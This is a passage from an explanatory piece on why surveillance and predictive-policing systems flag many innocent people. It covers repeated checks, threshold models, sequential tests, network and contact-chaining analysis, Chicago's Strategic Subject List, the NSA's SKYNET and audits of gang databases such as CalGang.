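The hit rate also falls if police keep every name. Suppose that 100 people in a population of one million are couriers and, generously, that the check catches all of them every week. Each week it flags the 100 couriers and about 1,000 innocent people, so 9% of the flags are right. After ten years the check is just as accurate, but a list of everyone it has ever flagged holds the same 100 couriers and about 406,000 innocent people. Only about 1 name in 4,000 belongs to a courier.

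In practice, repeated checks on the same person are not independent, because people's habits last. A retired couple who cross into Mexico for cheap dental care may trigger the same check every month, while someone who works from home may never trigger it. In the extreme case, the software flags the same 1,000 innocent people every week, and only 0.1% of the population has a flag after ten years. Each of those people would have 520 flags, which an officer could easily mistake for 520 separate pieces of evidence. Real systems fall between this case and full independence, so an auditor should ask how many different people a system has flagged since it began, as well as how accurate a single check is.

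### Any 15 matches out of 1,000

Adding new kinds of data also makes it more likely that innocent people will be flagged by chance. Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, has calculated how quickly these false flags increase. In this model, a system holds 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made, and compares each one with a list of things linked to crime. Each attribute of an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching the list, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

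Requiring 15 matches is less strict than it sounds, because the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose them. If an analyst named 15 attributes in advance, the chance that an innocent person would match all of them would be about 3 in 10^35.

The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events that have many chances to happen, gives the real figure. It needs only the average number of chance matches per innocent person, usually written λ:

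λ = 1,000 × 0.005 = 5

chance of exactly j matches = e^(−λ) × λ^j / j!

Adding up the chances of 15 matches, 16 matches and so on gives 0.0226%. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

The attributes can have different chances of matching, as long as each match is rare, because only the total λ matters. But the formula assumes that one match doesn't make another more likely. When matches come in clusters, the average stays at five but counts vary more from person to person, so more innocent people usually end up with high counts. Pollanen tried the formula on a public census sample of 30,162 people, using 15 ordinary facts about them, such as being married or working long hours. It predicted that 3.7% would match six or more, and 5.9% did. It predicted that 0.4% would match eight or more, and 0.3% did. These facts are much more common than the rare matches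 in the model, so this is only a rough check. Pollanen did not test the model on a working surveillance system, because the data are usually secret.

### When the data keep growing

Agencies tend to add cameras and databases over time. Pollanen assumes that the number of attributes starts at k₀ and grows by a factor of γ each year, that each attribute matches an innocent person with probability p, and that the threshold stays at m. The system's lifetime is then the time until the average innocent person has m matches:

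lifetime = ln(m / (k₀ × p)) / ln γ

One example is a border system that starts with 100 attributes, each with a 1% chance of matching, adds 50% more every year and flags anyone with five matches. Its lifetime is ln 5 / ln 1.5, or about four years. The Poisson formula shows what happens along the way:

| Years in use | Average chance matches | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
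| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 25% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 57% |

The lifetime formula therefore gives the time by which the system flags most innocent people, but the system flags many of them much earlier. If it screened a million travellers, it would flag about 3,700 innocent ones on its first day. Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is likely to flag at least one innocent person. By that standard, this system would be unreliable from the start if it screened more than about 270 travellers. Raising the threshold from five to ten extends the lifetime only to 5.7 years. If the data doubled every year, the lifetime would shrink to 2.3 years.

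No agency has published its growth rate, so the 50% is an assumption. But even if collection doesn't speed up, the total will eventually pass any fixed threshold if nobody deletes anything. Pollanen illustrates this with a year of crime reports from Chicago's 50 wards. After eight weeks, 22% of wards had passed 1,000 crimes, and after 32 weeks all of them had, because the counts were cumulative.

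If the data stop growing while the average is still below the threshold, the collapse never happens, which is one argument for deleting old records. But deletion does not remove the effect of repeated checks. Suppose the border system keeps only the latest year of data and an innocent person averages one match a year. At any given moment, 0.4% of innocent people have five or more matches, but over ten years at least 3.6% will have had that many at some point.

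### Whether a higher threshold solves the problem

Pollanen's conclusion that no change of threshold can prevent failure beyond a certain scale holds only if the threshold cannot rise with the amount of data. Suppose the system with 1,000 attributes doubles its data, so that the average innocent person has ten chance matches. If the threshold stays at 15, the system flags about 83,000 innocent people per million. Doubling the threshold to 30 reduces the expected number to 0.25.

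Pollanen's own theorem also implies that false flags become rarer as data grow if the threshold is always a set multiple of the average, such as three times. The paper argues that this would require the monitored population to grow impossibly fast. But the formula behind that argument gives the largest population the system can screen before a false flag is expected, so a rise in that number is an improvement. The warning still applies to any fixed threshold, such as Boston's ten points, if the agency keeps adding data.

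The better objection to a higher threshold is that guilty people may not reach it either. Suppose the million people include 100 couriers, each with an average of ten real signals on top of the usual chance matches. Suppose also that the extra data add chance matches but no real signals.

| Average chance matches | Threshold | Innocent people flagged | Couriers flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
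| 5 | 15 | 226 | 53 | 19% |
| 10 | 15 | 83,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 24 | 120 | 21 | 15% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 2 | 90% |

With twice the data, the agency cannot both catch most of the couriers and keep false flags low. Before the expansion, it caught 53 couriers with 226 false flags. Afterwards, a threshold of 24 brings false flags down to a similar level but catches only 21 couriers.

If the new data instead contain as many real signals as the old, couriers average 30 matches, and a threshold of 30 catches 52 of them with almost no false flags. Whether more data help therefore depends on the likelihood ratios of the new signals. An agency that adds a database without measuring these ratios cannot know whether it has improved its system or made it worse.

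### Unequal exposure

With a threshold of 30, the average innocent person has about a 1 in 4 million chance of being falsely flagged. But someone with twice the average exposure has 20 chance matches on average, and a 2% chance of reaching 30. If 1% of the million people have that much exposure, those 10,000 people would receive about 218 false flags on average, compared with about 0.25 for everyone else combined. People who drive for a living, as Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo did, are likely to be among the 10,000.

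Pollanen gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. The system holds 100 attributes and flags anyone with three matches. In neighbourhood A, where surveillance is light, each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching. In neighbourhood B, where it is heavy, the chance is 2%. A fourfold difference in exposure produces a 23-fold difference in false flags:

| Threshold | False flags in A | False flags in B | B compared with A |
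|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in both | 1,400 | 32,300 | 23 times |
| 5 in both | 17 | 5,300 | about 300 times |
| 3 in A, 6 in B | 1,400 | 1,700 | 1.2 times |

Everyone in the example is innocent, so a difference in crime cannot explain the gap. Raising the threshold for both neighbourhoods greatly reduces the total number of people flagged but widens the gap, because high counts are especially rare among people with little exposure. An agency that reported only the lower total would appear to have made the system fairer.

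A higher threshold for B alone nearly closes the gap. Pollanen accepts that this is possible but objects that it only builds the unequal surveillance into the rule, and argues that the real remedy is to collect data equally. A single threshold for B would also be too strict for some residents and too lenient for others, because they are not all checked equally often. Comparing each person's hits with the number of times they were checked would be more accurate, but that is impossible if the record contains only hits.

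The choice of attributes also determines who gets flagged. Pollanen counted attributes such as a high income, a graduate degree and a job in management in a census sample. Asian and Pacific Islander men had the most matches on average, about 2.5 times as many as Black women, who had the fewest. At a threshold of three, the men were four times as likely as the women to be flagged, and at seven they were 107 times as likely. At eight, the men made up 2% of the sample and 17% of the people flagged, though that was only about 16 people. These attributes aren't suspicious, but the same thing would happen to any group whose ordinary life matched an agency's list.

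A fixed-length list, such as Operation LASER's 12 names for each police area, still has this problem. More data cannot increase the number of flags, but people with high exposure have more chances to score and would tend to fill the list.

### Wald's test

Statisticians have worked on the problem of repeated checks since the 1940s, when factories and armies wanted to stop testing a batch of goods as soon as the answer was clear. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the standard method. Applied to a suspect, it starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score by the likelihood ratio of each new observation, including checks that find nothing. The user decides in advance what share of innocent people the test may wrongly flag, α, and what share of guilty people it may wrongly clear, β. Those choices fix two boundaries, which *Sequential Probability Ratio Test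 using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) gives in logarithmic form:

upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α)

The test flags the person if the score reaches the upper boundary and clears them if it falls to the lower one. While the score is between the two, the checks continue.

The signal in the earlier example turns up in 20% of checks on guilty people and 10% of checks on innocent ones, so a hit doubles the score and an empty check multiplies it by 8/9. If the test may flag 0.1% of innocent people and clear 20% of guilty ones, the boundaries are 800 for flagging and 0.2 for clearing. With one check a week, the test would take about 44 weeks on average to reach a decision on an innocent person and about 113 on a guilty one. These figures are slightly low because the score usually goes a little past the boundary. Wald and the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other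 test with error rates as low needs fewer checks on average, whether the person is guilty or innocent. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates their result.

The lower boundary matters most to an innocent person, because reaching it ends the test. CBP has published no rule for clearing a driver and ending the monitoring after enough ordinary driving.

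Harold Shipman is a well-known case where such a test suits the long-term monitoring of one person. He was an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients, most of them elderly, over more than twenty years. The death of one old patient is very weak evidence against a doctor, so only the accumulated record could have exposed him. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues ran a version of Wald's test on the records of his patients aged 65 and over. Their version adjusts for each patient's risk of dying, so that a doctor with frail patients does not look worse because more of them die. The closest equivalent for drivers would be to adjust for exposure.

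### Ville's inequality

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on false flags that holds even if an agency keeps watching indefinitely, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts. If a person is innocent, the chance that the running likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/a is at most a. For example, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however many checks the system makes. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) compares this to gambling, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%.

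The same signal shows why this works. An innocent person has a 10% chance of a hit, which multiplies the score by 2, and a 90% chance of an empty check, which multiplies it by 8/9. On average the score changes by a factor of

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the average score among innocent people stays at 1 for as long as the monitoring lasts. Now suppose the system freezes each person's score the first time it reaches 1,000. Because every further bet is fair, freezing a score does not change the average. If more than 1 in 1,000 innocent people had a score frozen at 1,000 or above, they alone would pull the average above 1, which is impossible.

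With a threshold of 1,000, a system watching a million innocent people would flag at most about 1,000 of them, no matter how long it ran. The weekly check at the start of this discussion flags 406,000 in ten years. But Ville's inequality limits only the false positive rate. If there are 100 couriers among the million and the system eventually flags them all, as few as 9% of its flags could be correct. An agency that wanted most of its flags to be correct would need a threshold of about 10,000.

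An agency can use a lower threshold if it commits to an end date. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate that threshold, and warns that monitoring past the end date may remove the protection against false flags. A programme that chose its threshold for a two-year pilot could not simply keep it for ten years.

### Scores that reset

A score that Ville's inequality covers can fall very low. In the example, a typical innocent person has a score of about 1/14,000 after five years of weekly checks. If he then started smuggling, his score would take about four more years of checks to return to 1. Engineers who monitor machines have the same problem, and many use CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. This is the same as never letting the score fall below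 1. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes the use of CUSUM against small but persistent attacks on sensors.

Resetting makes the system quicker to notice a change, but it discards evidence of innocence. Each time an innocent person's score falls below 1, the reset raises it back up, so the average score no longer stays at 1 and Ville's proof fails. Each reset also gives the person a new chance of being falsely flagged, and over an unlimited period this will eventually happen. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove this in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* for every method with a finite average wait before a false alarm, however long that wait is.

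A vendor may still describe such a system by its average wait before a false alarm, which can sound reassuring. For CUSUM, the waits roughly follow an exponential distribution, according to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, so the average is enough to calculate the risk over any period. With an average wait of 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the system wrongly flags about 41% of innocent people within ten years, the same as the simple weekly check. Other methods can produce many early false alarms despite a long average wait, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. A system that flagged half of innocent people in the first week and the other half after 2,000 weeks would also have an average wait of about 1,000 weeks.

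Monitoring usually continues after a false flag, so the same person can be flagged again. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) addresses this by limiting the expected number of false alarms per unit of time. At a rate of one false alarm per person every 1,000 weeks, a system watching a million innocent people would still produce about 520,000 false flags in ten years.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas take a similar approach for a system that watches many streams of data at once, such as many people's records, letting the permitted error grow in proportion to the time spent monitoring. An agency that would accept ten false flags over 520 weeks would set the rate at 10/520, or about 0.02 a week, and their method then gives the threshold. This is a realistic compromise, but the limit covers only the people whom the system currently flags. It isn't guaranteed for a list that keeps every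 past flag, such as a police database that never removes a name.

### What these methods need

The formulas work only if the likelihood ratios are right. If the signal turns up in 15% of checks on innocent people but the agency has assumed 10%, the average score among innocent people grows by more than 5% with every check, and even a typical innocent person's score drifts slowly upwards and eventually reaches any threshold. An agency could make this mistake by using figures from Montana in a Texas border town. It would in effect make the same mistake about anyone with 50% more exposure than average. Each person's expected number of hits therefore has to reflect how often the cameras see that person, rather than a single rate for the whole population.

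The agency must also count the checks that found nothing, because if it counts only hits, the average score among innocent people rises by 10% with every check. When signals share a cause, as the trips to see a sick mother did, the agency must calculate the likelihood ratio of each new signal given the earlier ones.

Wald's error rates and Ville's limit also apply only if the agency chooses its signals before it looks at the data. An officer who asks Flock's OS Investigate for unusual movements and then treats the results as evidence has chosen the pattern after seeing who matches it.

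English hospitals show that a large public system can meet most of these conditions. Since 2007, a unit at Imperial College London has looked for unusually high death rates in about 135 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* explains that the unit uses CUSUM charts for 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. The national records cover every admission, including patients who survived, and the unit calculates each patient's risk of dying from factors such as age and illness. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* reports that the alerts played a critical part in exposing problems at Mid Staffordshire, a trust whose failures led to a public inquiry.

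These charts reset, so they will produce false alarms if they run long enough. Hospital statisticians allow for this when they respond to an alert. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applied the method to newborn babies in poor condition, recommends checking the data for errors before looking for the cause. A mistaken alert about a hospital takes up some staff time, whereas a mistaken flag on a driver may lead to a roadside search.

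An agency can estimate its false positive rate without knowing who is guilty. The *SPRT-z* paper, on online experiments, measured error rates by simulation because the theoretical boundaries determine them only approximately. CBP could run its software on several years of stored plate records for a random sample of drivers and count how many it flags at least once. Because smugglers are so rare, nearly all of the drivers would be innocent, so the share flagged would be close to the false positive rate over the whole period. CBP could then break this rate down by neighbourhood and by how often cameras saw each car.

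## Testing suspicion drawn from a person's associations

The signals discussed so far come mostly from what a person did, but monitoring systems also record whom the person knows. Analysts usually reason from contact, position in a network or movement. Someone who phones a suspect may be an accomplice, someone who connects many suspects may be an organiser, and someone whose car is repeatedly seen near a suspect's car may be travelling with him. These inferences are sometimes right, but they also cast suspicion on the suspect's mother, his neighbours, his probation officer and the colleague who gives him a lift. If a smuggler has 20 people close to him and two of them help him smuggle, flagging all 20 is wrong about 18 of them.

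### Three steps from one suspect

Following contacts outwards from a suspect is called contact chaining. Until 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, did this with records of Americans' phone calls. An analyst started from a number with a suspected link to terrorism, known as the seed. Software then found every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each person has 75 contacts and nobody shares any, each step multiplies the reach by 75:

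| Steps from the seed | Numbers reached, no shared contacts | Numbers reached, half of contacts already in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 5,625 | about 2,800 |
| 3 | 421,875 | about 105,000 |

The right-hand column is more realistic, because a suspect's friends tend to know each other. Even so, three steps reach as many people as live in a small city. If ten of the 421,875 people at the third step were accomplices, about 1 in 42,000 would deserve the suspicion.

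Before an NSA analyst could search from a phone number, called a seed, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The rules required no such finding for the other numbers in the resulting chain of contacts. In 2012 the agency used about 300 seeds and began to gather the chains in a single store. If each number had 75 contacts, the store would cover more than 120 million numbers, and analysts could search it for foreign intelligence without suspecting the number they entered. The agency normally deleted call records after five years, but it could keep those that a search had returned.

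Belonging to so large a group is weak evidence of guilt. If a share p of innocent people have a signal, it can multiply the odds of guilt by at most 1/p. Suppose that 400 million phone numbers are in use and the store contains 30% of them. Even if it contained every terrorist's number, finding a number there would raise the odds of guilt by a factor of at most 3.3. In 2014 a government review recommended that analysts stop two steps from a seed number, which would reduce the numbers each seed reaches from about 427,000 to 5,700.

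Some phone numbers also connect people who have nothing to do with each other. A pharmacy's number puts all its customers within two steps of one another. The NSA removed numbers with very high call volumes from the data analysts used, but the number of a busy landlord or a school secretary could easily fall below any cut-off.

### The person in the middle

Analysts often measure a person's position in a network by counting their links or how often they lie on the shortest path between two other people. Both measures can pick out an organiser, but they can also pick out someone whose work brings them into contact with suspects.

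Suppose two rival gangs have ten members each. Every member knows the other nine in the gang, and an outreach worker who tries to keep the peace knows all 20. Each gang member has ten links, counting the one to her, and she has 20. The shortest paths between members of different gangs, 100 in all, also run through her. Software that identifies go-betweens by counting links or shortest paths would rank her first on both measures. A defence lawyer or social worker with clients in both gangs would look the same.

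The network data cannot correct this mistake, because she would have the same links if she were a criminal broker. An investigator has to learn why each link exists, and a record that stores only "contact with known member" omits that information.

### Gunshot victims in Chicago

Networks carry information about violence. *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, by Green, Horel and Papachristos, linked people whom Chicago police had arrested together between 2006 and 2014. The largest connected network held 138,163 people, and 9,773 of them, or 7%, were shot in that period. In the model, each shooting raises the risk for people close to the victim, and the extra risk fades with time. The model attributed 63% of the shootings to this contagion. On average, victims were shot 125 days after the person from whom the risk had apparently spread.

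The researchers then used the model to list the 1% of the network most at risk each day, about 1,400 people. Listed people were the victims in 6.5% of the shootings, compared with 4.3% when the list was based only on demographic information. Being on the daily list therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. But if the test covered all nine years, it involved about 4.5 million daily listings and 728 shootings of listed people, so a listed person's chance of being shot that day was about 1 in 6,200.

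Even these figures are probably too favourable. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* that the model used arrest links that would not yet have existed on the day of the prediction, and that the researchers tested it on the same data they had fitted it to. The study also modelled who was getting shot, not who was shooting, as Green told *Communications of the ACM*.

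The gap between groups and individuals is just as wide in a related conference paper, *Unraveling Gun Violence Epidemics Using Network Science*. It found that 70% of Chicago's nonfatal gunshot victims were in co-offending networks containing less than 6% of the city's people. But if about 1 resident in 1,000 becomes a gunshot victim each year, as Heller and colleagues estimate, the yearly risk for people in those networks is only a little over 1%.

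Heller and colleagues avoided the flaws they had found in the earlier work. They trained a model on 20 years of police records for almost 644,000 people, using only information available at the time of each prediction, and tested it on a later 18-month period. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% were shot during that period, 106 times the average rate in Chicago. Predictions based on police records probably can't be much more accurate than this, even though about five in six of the 500 were not shot.

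They also measured how much the network contributed by removing information and retraining the model. Among the 4,244 people at highest predicted risk, the full model found 486 future victims. It found 432 without people's own arrest histories, and 383 without either those or their associates' histories. Removing only the associates' histories made no clear difference for a group of that size. Most of the predictive information in the network was already in each person's own record, so an analyst who scores a man's arrests and then adds points for his associates is largely counting the same evidence twice.

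### The Strategic Subject List

Chicago police began using co-arrest links to single people out in 2013. In the pilot version of the Strategic Subject List, a model built at the Illinois Institute of Technology counted how many of a person's past co-arrestees had later died by homicide, and how many of those co-arrestees' own co-arrestees had, giving more weight to recent links. The model was meant to find likely homicide victims. Police reviewed the scores and put 426 people on the list.

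Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice*. Over the next year, 3 of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) died by homicide. That was 233 times the rate among residents with no criminal record, but the prediction did not come true within the year for the other 423. Of the city's 405 homicide victims, 402 were not on the list.

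The evaluators tested whether the list protected people by comparing its members with similar people who were not on it, weighting the comparison group by risk score, age, arrests and other factors. Listed people were no less likely to become victims. They were 50% more likely to have a contact card, the form on which officers record a street encounter, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest figure is uncertain because it rests on nine people on the list and five in the comparison group.

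Police said the extra arrests happened because officers had looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. The officers had received almost no guidance on what else to do with it. They were thus using a prediction that a man might die as a reason to investigate him. The evaluators thought this might have helped solve some shootings, and they found no convincing evidence that the list had provoked any. But only 2% of the people on the list were arrested for a shooting that year.

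The list then grew far beyond the pilot. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, because the model scored everyone whom police had arrested in the four years before the calculation. The model's fifth version no longer used co-arrest links, but the only training material for commanders still described them. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, while the department's data listed 16.3% as confirmed members.

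Errors in these scores could last for years. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and the model counted arrests even when a court had acquitted the person. In 2015, officers began mentioning scores in arrest reports, and prosecutors sometimes received them. Under a department order, a person whom police had warned because of their score could face harsher charges if arrested later. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

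Saunders and colleagues report the developers' figure that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, as victims or offenders. That is a large improvement on the pilot. Weaker evidence suggests that the list led police to bring poor cases. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, compared people on either side of an eligibility boundary and found that those eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of every charge. The result came mainly from people with earlier drug arrests. Police may have arrested listed people on thinner evidence, though one thesis is not enough to establish that.

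### SKYNET

SKYNET, an NSA programme, looked for people who behaved like known suspects, whether or not they had been in contact with those suspects. According to the NSA's leaked slides, *SKYNET* (2012), analysts had seven phones they attributed to al-Qaeda couriers and wanted to find similar ones among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. They described each phone by 80 features of its calls and travel. They trained a classifier on six of the couriers' phones and a sample of 100,000 others, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this with each courier's phone left out in turn.

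At a setting that missed half of the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones. Adding phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" brought this down to 0.008%. Those are low false positive rates, and they correspond to likelihood ratios of about 280 and 6,250. The slides do not give a base rate. Suppose that 100 couriers were among the 55 million:

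| Training data | False positive rate | Innocent phones flagged | Couriers flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven known phones | 0.18% | 99,000 | 50 | 0.05% |
| With numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 50 | 1.1% |

With 1,000 couriers, the better version would have a hit rate of about 10%. The miss rate is also very uncertain, because with only seven couriers, finding or missing one more changes it by 14 percentage points.

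Another reason for the analysts' confidence was that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, when a random selection would have included fewer than one. The classifier was much better than chance at picking out phones the agency already suspected, but this doesn't mean those suspicions were right. The other 479 phones had no such support.

Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera, had the highest score among people whose phones had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. His slide called him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has denied. A reporter who interviews militants has to travel where they travel, and a classifier that uses only call and movement data cannot distinguish the reporter from the militants. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* cautions that outsiders do not know whether the agency later refined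 the system, abandoned it or acted on its results.

### Cars and phones that move together

The NSA also searched for unknown associates by looking for people whose movements crossed those of a known target. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA's haul* (2013) reported that the agency collected phone locations in bulk for this purpose, although it had no reason to think most of the phone users mattered to national security. Officials said the programmes were lawful and aimed at foreign targets.

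The agency knew that similar travel alone did not show that two people were connected. In an overview of these methods, the NSA (2013) suggested that contact chains, handset swapping and similar habits might help analysts tell a real relationship from a shared route. Many of the methods also placed a phone at the centre of the area its network reported, since the agency could not tell where in that area the phone was. Two strangers at opposite ends of the area would therefore appear to be in the same place. Roads and railways add to the problem because strangers travel along the same routes.

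Licence plate readers locate a car much more precisely, but shared routes still produce false associates. Stanley describes Flock's alerts on vehicles that often appear together as a way to track people's associations. Suppose a suspect passes a camera at some point between 8:00 and 8:30 every working morning, and 1,000 other commuters do the same. On any given day, the chance that a particular commuter passes within two minutes of him is

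1 − (28/30)² = 13%

Over 250 working days, that commuter and the suspect appear together about 32 times. A rule that flagged every car seen with the suspect at least ten times a year would flag practically all 1,000. If the same road had ten cameras, each commuter would have about 320 joint sightings, all from the same 32 drives.

A better test compares the number of joint sightings with the number expected for two unconnected drivers on those roads. Five joint sightings on remote roads at three in the morning could be much stronger evidence of a link than 32 on the way to work. But passing this test shows only that two people travel together, and a husband who drives behind his wife to her sister's house would pass it easily.

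### How a wrong link spreads

An error in one person's record can spread to everyone connected to that person. Suppose a mistyped digit adds a stranger's number to the first step of a phone chain. If each person has 75 contacts, the mistake brings in the stranger, 75 people at the second step and 5,625 at the third. Correcting the digit later does not help those 5,701 people unless someone also removes every signal that came from the mistake.

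False labels spread in a similar way. Suppose 1 in 10 teenagers in a neighbourhood belongs to a gang, and 40% of members, but only 10% of other teenagers, have a recorded contact with any given member. Contact with a confirmed member then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if police label everyone with such a contact, 31% of the new labels are right. Suppose police next label the contacts of those teenagers, and contact with a wrongly labelled teenager is equally common among members and non-members. Then 18% of the second round of labels are right, and 15% of the third. Labels from every round look the same in the database, but after a few rounds they are hardly more accurate than labels assigned at random. Boston's points for contact with known associates allowed this kind of chain.

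Missing links also distort the results. A co-arrest network contains a link only where police made an arrest, so Chicago gave no score to a gunshot victim whom police had never arrested, while someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour could get one. Heller and colleagues could not make predictions for victims who were absent from the records, so their model covered 78% of Black male victims but half or fewer of the victims in other groups. It did not exaggerate the average risk of Black men, whose share of predicted victims closely matched their share of actual ones.

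Heavier policing affects network measures more than simple counts. If officers in one area record twice as many links per person as officers elsewhere, each person there has twice as many recorded direct contacts, but up to four times as many people two steps away and eight times as many three steps away. The gap widens with each step, so a system that counts distant links penalises people in heavily policed areas most.

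### Offering help and ranking leads

The best defence of these methods is that a weak prediction can still be useful if acting on it does little harm when it is wrong. Saunders and colleagues, writing about Chicago, argued that false positives matter less when the response is benign and cheap, but can become a huge problem when it is invasive. Green and colleagues urged cities to offer likely victims social services instead of additional surveillance.

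A Chicago programme called READI offered men predicted to be at risk of involvement in gun violence an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men, some chosen by an algorithm and others referred by people who knew them. Joining was voluntary and, according to Heller and colleagues, the organisers told police nothing about the men the algorithm picked. A wrong prediction used up a place that someone else could have taken, but it did not harm the man himself unless the offer stigmatised or endangered him.

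The trial's clearest results were for men referred by outreach workers. Bhatt and colleagues report that arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% in this group, and victimisations by 43%. Most of the decline came from men whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. Men referred by the algorithm alone benefited less. The outreach workers knew things about the men that police records did not contain, and the algorithm helped identify which of their referrals faced the most danger.

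Police also use focused deterrence, in which they warn people at high risk of violence about the consequences and offer them support. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most such programmes reduced violence. It contrasts these programmes with Chicago's list, which it calls a secret watchlist. Participants in the programmes that Saunders and colleagues reviewed were chosen by human judgment, so the success of those programmes is not evidence that network scores work.

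The other reply is that investigators should use a network only to rank leads, which they then check. This is a reasonable use, especially when there is already good evidence against the suspect from whom the search starts. An investigator with time to examine 50 people does better with a ranking that has a likelihood ratio of 6 than with a random list. The ranking does no lasting harm if the check uses evidence from another source and someone records who has been cleared.

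But a ranking also affects whom police overlook. In the year after Chicago released its pilot list, police arrested nine people on it for shootings. They also arrested 84 people for shootings who were not on the list but had at least one link to a homicide victim. Detectives who started with the list after each shooting would have begun with the wrong group about nine times in ten. They would then find evidence mainly against people on the list, and the resulting arrests would make the list look more accurate than it was.

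## Auditing the stored records

Police who look for leads in a list, as Chicago's detectives did, depend on each name being there for a good reason. Outsiders have checked this most thoroughly for gang databases, which are police lists of people recorded as gang members or associates, usually without a conviction. Officers and clerks typed in most of these entries by hand, but the entries contain the same kinds of information as the newer systems, such as tattoos, photographs and time spent with suspected gang members. They also stay on file for years, and many agencies can search them. Since 2016, auditors in California, Chicago, Texas and New York and the data protection regulator in Britain have each examined one of these databases.

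### How an audit works

An auditor starts with the full list of people and draws a sample, ideally at random, so that the police cannot choose which records to show. For each person in the sample, the auditor asks for the original evidence behind every reason on file, such as an arrest report, a card from a street stop or a screenshot. The auditor then compares that evidence with the entry and with the department's rule for listing people.

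A computer can run other tests on every record in the database to look for impossible birth dates, deletion dates set too far ahead and reviews that never happened. The remaining questions are who can log in, which other agencies have received copies, and whether anyone told the person being monitored.

The sample doesn't need to be large. If 13 of 100 randomly chosen entries are bad, the true rate is probably between 7% and 21%, whether the database holds 10,000 people or a million. But a sample only measures the error rate, so errors in the records outside it remain uncorrected.

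### California

Police forces across California share a database called CalGang, which held records on more than 150,000 people in November 2015. To list someone as a gang member, an agency generally needed two of ten criteria, such as gang tattoos or an admission. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) examined the records of 100 people, 25 listed by each of four agencies, and traced all 563 criteria recorded for them to the source documents. It found no adequate support for 131 criteria, or 23%, and concluded that 13 of the 100 people should not have been listed.

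A smaller share of people than of criteria lacked support, because a person with five or six criteria on file can lose several and still have the two required. If the rate for people held across the state, about 20,000 people would have been in CalGang without good reason. This estimate is rough at best, since the auditors did not pick the four agencies at random.

Some kinds of evidence held up much worse than others:

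| Reason on file | Checked | Unsupported | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by a reliable informant | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Arrested for an offence consistent with gang activity | 70 | 29 | 41% |
| Seen with documented gang members | 98 | 28 | 29% |
| Admitted being a gang member | 136 | 31 | 23% |
| Gang tattoos | 104 | 16 | 15% |
| Seen in gang areas | 63 | 6 | 10% |
| All ten criteria | 563 | 131 | 23% |

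Even an admission, which ought to be the strongest of these reasons, can be recorded wrongly. In Sonoma County, a man's CalGang record listed him as having admitted gang membership in a jail interview, but the interview record shows that he said he was not currently a member and asked not to be housed with that gang. The only supported reason in his file was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented member had left.

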